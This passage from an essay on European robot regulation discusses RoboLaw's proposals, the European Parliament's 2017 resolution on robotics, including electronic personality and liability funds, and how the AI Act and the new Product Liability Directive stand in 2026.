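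The authors' case that strict liability adds little safety is also weaker than it looks. They cite Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar of law and economics, for the theory that strict liability gives producers no more incentive to make safe products than fault liability does. But careless producers still pay under fault liability, so the theory does not support abolishing liability. The authors also observe that Europeans rarely bring product liability claims. If so, such claims can hardly be a heavy burden on European firms. As they note, Volvo even announced in 2015 that it would accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode.

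The evidence for an exemption for driverless cars is therefore thin. There is a stronger case for a no-fault fund for prostheses because the market is small and the users need help. Strict liability could still apply if the fund paid victims quickly and then recovered money from producers of defective hands, but this would bring back part of the risk that Bertolini wanted to remove.

### Social norms: follow them or change them

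Legislators may want to promote a robot that much of the public distrusts. Leenes and colleagues consider whether the law should follow such attitudes or try to change them, and use human autonomy as their example. They understand autonomy both as freedom from interference and as the ability to make meaningful choices.

A care robot that intrudes on an older person's privacy may still increase her autonomy, since she may feel free to move around more if she knows help is close. The article cites a warning by Amanda and Noel Sharkey about "authoritarian robotics", in which a machine that turns off a forgotten cooker might develop into one that keeps its owner indoors. It also describes a smart home that Roger Orpwood and colleagues adapted for a man with dementia. The system turned off taps and the cooker if he left them on, but he could override it. This is only one case, but it shows that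 careful design can sometimes protect a person without taking control away.

Driverless cars likewise take a pleasure from people who enjoy driving and give freedom to blind people. The authors warn that officials who look only at accidents and fuel will misunderstand why people resist these cars. They recommend finding out which values are at stake before legislating, and where necessary trying to "modify social visions that are based on confused debates". That last step needs more caution than they give it, because some drivers understand the risks and would still rather drive themselves, and the article offers no way to distinguish their preference from confusion.

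### Code: effective rules and legitimate ones

Techno-regulation builds a norm into a device to make the norm hard or impossible to break. For example, a full-height metro turnstile stops passengers who would ignore a sign telling them to buy a ticket. The authors expect such rules to be very effective but worry about their legitimacy. A company may impose a rule without consulting those it affects, as the entertainment industry did with the region codes on DVDs. Users may discover the rule only when the machine blocks something they try to do. Following the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, the authors add that people who cannot break a rule lose the freedom to do right by choice.

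The article's main example is privacy in care robots. A designer can make the robot blur faces, delete data after use and restrict who sees the rest. Much of data protection law is harder to program because legislators deliberately left it open to interpretation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, but allows them with explicit consent. It is unclear whether a patient could consent once, during setup, or would have to consent every time the robot made an important decision about medication. Visitors might also have to consent, and a person with dementia may be unable to. An insurer that owned the robot could program it to steer the patient towards a lifestyle the insurer approved of.

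Even so, robots need some built-in law. A car that can only drive on the right cannot enter the United Kingdom, so it must be able to switch between sets of traffic rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) is a more recent attempt that uses formal legal rules to limit the actions a robot may plan. The difficulty described in the 2017 article remains. One legal conclusion can translate into many physical limits, and the 2026 system has to handle violations and conflicting norms because its designers expect both.

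### The proposed answers

Leenes and colleagues want European fundamental rights to guide all four choices and soft law to fill in the details. They admit that rights do not settle these choices, because governments see technology as a cure for social problems and tend to let aims such as security override other values.

The article also addresses the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, regulators know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time they know more, change has become expensive or impossible. The article proposes responsible research and innovation as a response. One version gives engineers a ready-made method, such as a risk assessment, to apply from the start. Another relies on a continuing process in which participants work out the relevant values together. The article acknowledges that powerful participants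 can dominate these discussions and define the problem to suit themselves. Continuous review may help regulators notice a mistake sooner, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has yet.

For legislation, they recommend "smart regulation", in which governments would review rules regularly, involve professional bodies and interest groups, and combine binding controls with guidance, warnings and incentives. Some laws would have sunset clauses, which make them expire on a set date unless legislators renew them. In support, they cite the slow reform of EU medical device law, which began in 2008 and was still unfinished when they wrote.

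They acknowledge the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, and warn that rules without enforcement may achieve nothing. Flexible rules also reduce legal certainty. A firm designing a hand to last ten years would want to know whether the no-fault fund would still exist in year nine. They propose a careful mix of instruments but do not say how much certainty they would give up.

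*Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) discusses regulatory dilemmas in relation to discrimination by robots that learn. It adds that lawyers often lack the technical knowledge to spot gaps in the law, while most developers do not know the law. Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch Villaronga, whose LIAISON project tries to bring robot developers and policymakers together, are less confident in existing rules than the 2017 authors were. They argue that legislation was unprepared for machine learning and that developers cannot tell which frameworks to follow. Machine learning also fits awkwardly with the 2017 article's definition of a robot, because a robot that learns from data may behave in ways nobody programmed.

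## Whether robots need their own law: the European debate since 2014

In his part of the 2014 Parliament paper, Bertolini advised the EU against a single law for robots. Less than three years later, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on civil law rules for robotics. The MEP who led that work credited RoboLaw with inspiring it. Still, Bertolini and Parliament both wanted separate rules for particular machines. They differed mainly on whether a robot's autonomy is a reason to change the law.

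### The case for separate rules

Bertolini began with the difficulty of defining a robot, which also arose in the 2017 article. In his chapters of the 2014 paper, part of the collection by Heusel and colleagues, he concluded that "robot" is a word from science fiction with no technical meaning in engineering or law. The word is convenient shorthand but a poor way to decide who falls under a rule.

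Bertolini's argument about effects is stronger. A robotic vacuum cleaner and a driverless car both operate unattended, but only the car could change how people travel or reduce road deaths. Driverless cars and prosthetic limbs share little technology, but both raise the legal problem of who pays when they malfunction. Bertolini still wanted different solutions for them, because car insurance is already widespread and the market for prostheses is small. He advised legislators to take one class of application at a time, examine its effects on people's rights, and then consider matters such as competition and possible military use before deciding whether to encourage it.

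He also thought the legal vacuum was smaller than people supposed. In his 2014 Robohub article, he wrote that if somebody invented a time machine tomorrow, existing law would already regulate every aspect of it. According to a 2017 Robohub comment on the resolution, the useful questions are which rules already apply to a robot, what incentives they create and whether those incentives are desirable.

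This approach is harder to apply to robots that do several jobs. Bertolini described Robot-ERA, an EU project that developed three connected robots to assist people in daily life. One helped inside the home, another carried goods within the building, and the third could go to a shop and buy something. Rules on care, street traffic and sales might all apply to them. Bertolini thought it was too early to analyse the risks of such varied machines in detail. But if the outdoor robot knocks somebody over, that person needs to know who will pay, whatever errand the robot was on. Palmerini's own chapters are more compatible with a common rule on who pays, since she accepted binding EU rules on problems that several applications share.

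### The case for common rules

The European Parliament's best argument was that a robot that learns from experience may cause harm its maker could not have predicted, and the victim may be unable to trace that harm to a defect or to anyone's mistake. In the recitals (the introductory reasons) of Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), MEPs concluded that the existing rules would not be enough for such robots. The problem could arise with a care robot or a delivery robot, which supports a rule covering both.

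MEPs also had commercial reasons. They wanted approval in one member state to apply across the EU, so that manufacturers would not have to repeat tests in every country. And they feared that Europe would otherwise have to accept standards set elsewhere, as Bertolini had warned in 2014.

MEPs asked the Commission for a common definition of a "smart robot". It would gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, have at least a minor physical support and not be alive. The main text makes learning from experience an optional criterion, but the annex lists it without saying it is optional. The definition leaves out software with no body, even though the resolution also deals with AI. It also fits the da Vinci surgical robot poorly, because a surgeon controls it, although the resolution has a passage on surgical robots.

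Parliament wanted an EU register of advanced robots but left the Commission to decide which categories to include. It also asked the Commission to consider a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, which would give technical, ethical and regulatory advice and might run the register. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg MEP responsible for the text, said in *A European perspective on robot law*, an interview with Weng (2016), that she wanted the agency to employ philosophers as well as engineers and lawyers.

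On liability, MEPs asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which focuses on the person able to reduce a risk and deal with its consequences. In the main text they asked it to study compulsory insurance, backed by a fund for accidents that no policy covers. In the annex they called for both the insurance and the fund. Owners or manufacturers might pay into a fund once, when the robot went on sale, or throughout its life. Each robot would have a registration number, so anyone dealing with it could look up its fund.

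Parts of this plan are hard to reconcile. MEPs suggested limiting the liability of people who contributed to a fund. They also insisted that, except for property damage, victims should not receive less compensation merely because a robot had caused the harm. If the limit applied to injuries, either the fund would have to pay the rest or the victim would not receive it. The same principle is hard to reconcile with RoboLaw's no-fault fund, which would usually pay less than a court would award.

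Although its title suggests a uniform set of rules, the resolution has separate passages on cars, drones, care robots, medical robots and human enhancement. MEPs described their approach as gradual, and some wanted to go more slowly still. In the debate of 15 February (European Parliament, 2017), Michał Boni of the civil liberties committee said it was "not the time for strong regulation". He preferred soft law and adjustments to existing rules, although he also wanted AI registered and monitored.

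### The vote and the Commission's reply

The Legal Affairs Committee approved the draft on 12 January 2017, according to European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament adopted it on 16 February by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Those figures come from the minutes in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017).

The European Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), wrongly gives the result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The minutes show that those figures come from a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital about liability. The resolution itself received 396 votes, which makes its margin much narrower. A formal request for legislation needs the support of a majority of all MEPs, including those who are absent. Parliament then had 751 seats, so the resolution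 needed 376 votes and received 20 more than that.

The proposal to study a legal status for robots also survived narrowly, when an attempt to delete it failed by 285 votes to 313. In another paragraph, MEPs wrote that responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot "at least at the present stage". They voted separately on that qualification and kept it.

The Commission could refuse Parliament's requests but had to give reasons, according to the European Parliament's Polish-language press release *Roboty i sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). The Commission replied on 16 May 2017. The National Law Review reported that it announced work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. It preferred an advisory body to a new agency, and it never proposed the directive on robotics.

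### How much influence RoboLaw had

RoboLaw's link with the resolution dates from the committee's workshop of 24 September 2014. The organisers chose its five topics, which included robotics, partly to prepare MEPs for issues likely to arise before 2019. Delvaux, a former minister who joined Parliament in 2014, told Weng that she learned about RoboLaw at a workshop that autumn and that the project's results "laid the cornerstone of our work".

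Some of the wording supports her. Bertolini had written that the EU should define "the minimal professional requirements" for surgeons who use robots. MEPs called for "the minimum professional requirements" and, like him, referred to "the highest degree of professional competence". Both texts also recommend black boxes to record what robots do, and cite Article 4 of the UN disability convention in support of assistive technology.

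Bertolini later presented his research on liability and risk management at a public hearing of the committee, as Sant'Anna School announced. The school's article *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation* describes his approach as focusing on whoever is able "to minimize risks and deal with negative impacts". The resolution defines risk management in almost identical words. The article is undated, but it describes the committee's assessment of his proposal as still to come, so Bertolini is the more likely source of the wording.

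Sant'Anna School also wrote that RoboLaw "contributes to the drafting of the new European regulation on robotics". This overstates the project's role, since Parliament's text was only a request and no such regulation followed. The National Law Review also exaggerates when it says that the resolution "is based on" RoboLaw's reports. MEPs had other sources, including a study for Parliament's own science and technology panel. They cited that study, but not RoboLaw, at the start of the resolution.

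MEPs therefore seem to have adopted several of RoboLaw's practical proposals, but not its advice against treating robots as a single legal category. The documents link the project and Bertolini to the resolution, but do not indicate that Palmerini drafted any of it.

### Robots as legal persons

The most controversial proposal also has a precedent in the 2014 paper, where Bertolini suggested that the law could in some cases give a care robot legal personality, as it does with a company. The robot would pay for any damage it caused from its own capital. If it earned fees for its services, the owner could take part of them as a dividend and leave the rest to cover future claims. People could buy and sell shares in the robot, and it could make certain contracts that its owner had authorised.

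Bertolini presented this as a policy choice aimed at "shielding the humans behind the robot", and did not base it on any quality of the robot. He noted that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

Parliament gave a different reason, based on what the robot can do. It asked the Commission to consider whether, in the long run, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Bertolini, by contrast, had argued that autonomy and the ability to learn should not be the main grounds for new rules. Delvaux told Weng that electronic personality could be an option later, after legislators had dealt with more urgent matters such as self-driving cars and drones. In the plenary debate she said there was no question of treating robots like humans, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules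 on robotics*.

Legal personality for robots would have some practical advantages. A victim would have one obvious defendant instead of having to choose between the manufacturer, the programmer and the owner. A business dealing with a robot could check how much money was available to cover its liabilities.

The main objection is that a robot's capital may not cover the harm it causes. A robot with €50,000 could not fully compensate somebody for a €400,000 injury, and its owner would be protected from paying the difference. Requiring more capital would be wasteful. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a €400,000 injury. If every robot had to hold enough to pay for one injury, their owners would tie up €400 million. An insurer would expect about one claim a year, so it could cover the average loss for €400 per robot a year, plus its costs and a reserve for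 bad years.

Incentives are another problem. The people who run a company have a reason to be careful because they may lose money or their jobs if it causes harm. Making a robot pay does not give it the same reason, so the law still has to put pressure on those who design and use it. Limiting their losses reduces that pressure.

A robot's autonomy also does not necessarily leave victims without anyone to sue. MEPs acknowledged in one recital that manufacturers, operators, owners and users could already be strictly liable for what a robot did. Legislators can fill any remaining gap by naming the person who must pay, as many countries do with car owners.

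In April 2018 more than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission opposing electronic personality. One of their arguments was that its supporters overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. That argument has weakened as AI has improved, but the objections about money and incentives do not depend on how capable robots are. In October 2020 Parliament abandoned electronic personality in a new resolution on liability for AI, which stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

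### Palmerini's articles since 2017

In 2017 Palmerini published two articles on European robot law, "Regulating Robotics in Europe: a Perplexed View" and "Towards a Robotics Law at the EU level?". According to its abstract, the first gives an overview of recent European activity and discusses Parliament's resolution in light of debates in the social sciences. It covers whether robotics is a matter for European law and how to define a robot. One section covers RoboLaw and the critique of "robotic exceptionalism", the view that robots are different enough to need special legal treatment. Other sections cover filling legal gaps, liability for damage, sector-specific regulation and "horizontal" rules that apply across sectors.

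In 2020 she returned to legal personality in a text listed on her Sant'Anna School staff page. Its Italian title is a question about whether legal personality for artificial agents is "a solution in search of a problem". Her titles since 2023, on AI liability, self-driving cars and the AI Act, show that she has moved from robots to AI, as EU legislation did.

### EU law in December 2026

The EU never adopted a general law on robots. In 2023 it replaced its rules on machinery. In 2024 it passed a new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence whether or not it is part of a robot.

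| Issue | 2014 Parliament paper | Parliament's 2017 resolution | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Separate rules by application | Common rules for smart robots, with some for particular sectors | Common AI rules, with duties that depend mainly on use |
| Producer's liability | Limits or exemptions for some useful robots | Strict liability or risk management | Strict liability for defects, with no cap |
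| Compensation | Car insurance; a no-fault fund for prostheses | Compulsory insurance and a fund | Compulsory motor insurance, but no general scheme for robots |
| Register | No proposal | Register of advanced robots | Database of certain high-risk AI systems |
| Supervision | Larger role for standards bodies | Possible EU agency | National authorities and an AI Office within the Commission |
| Legal personality | Possible for some care robots | An option to study | None |

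The AI Act follows much of RoboLaw's functional approach. It bans some uses of AI and puts strict duties on others that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer's system for choosing between job applicants is high-risk, for example, while similar software in a video game usually is not. As in other EU product law, systems that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply. This gives standards bodies the kind of role Bertolini wanted, but it also raises Palmerini's concern about leaving decisions that affect rights to technical experts.

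However, the Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, which refers to autonomy. It does not cover a simple remote-controlled robot, even one that does the same job as an AI system and endangers the same people. The Act also does more to restrict harmful uses than to reward valuable ones, so it reflects only half of Palmerini's argument about rights. Many of its duties have not yet taken effect. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, those for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

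The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, includes some of Parliament's ideas about physical robots. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* describes it as a "limited and conservative" fulfilment of the 2017 vision. The regulation covers machine safety, but not the wider questions of insurance and legal status that MEPs had raised. Driverless cars have their own approval rules and remain subject to compulsory motor insurance, an arrangement close to RoboLaw's advice.

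EU legislators departed furthest from that advice on product liability. Bertolini had suggested caps or exemptions for some producers, and the 1985 directive allowed member states to set a cap in certain cases. The new directive removes that option and makes claims easier. Software, including AI, counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to learn after it goes on sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. This addresses much of Parliament's concern about learning robots without creating a new kind of legal person.

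Bertolini reported that the da Vinci surgical robot could record every command it received, but that hospitals and patients normally had no direct access to the data. He proposed that patients should be able to obtain it on request. The new directive partly meets this proposal by letting a court order a producer to disclose relevant evidence, but the patient first has to bring a plausible claim. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A robotic hand sold earlier stays under the 1985 rules, even if it fails years later.

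Claims against people other than producers remain less uniform. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove that somebody's fault had led an AI system to cause harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone injured by a defective care robot will therefore have broadly the same claim against its producer in Italy as in Germany, but a claim against a nursing home for using the robot carelessly will still depend on national law.
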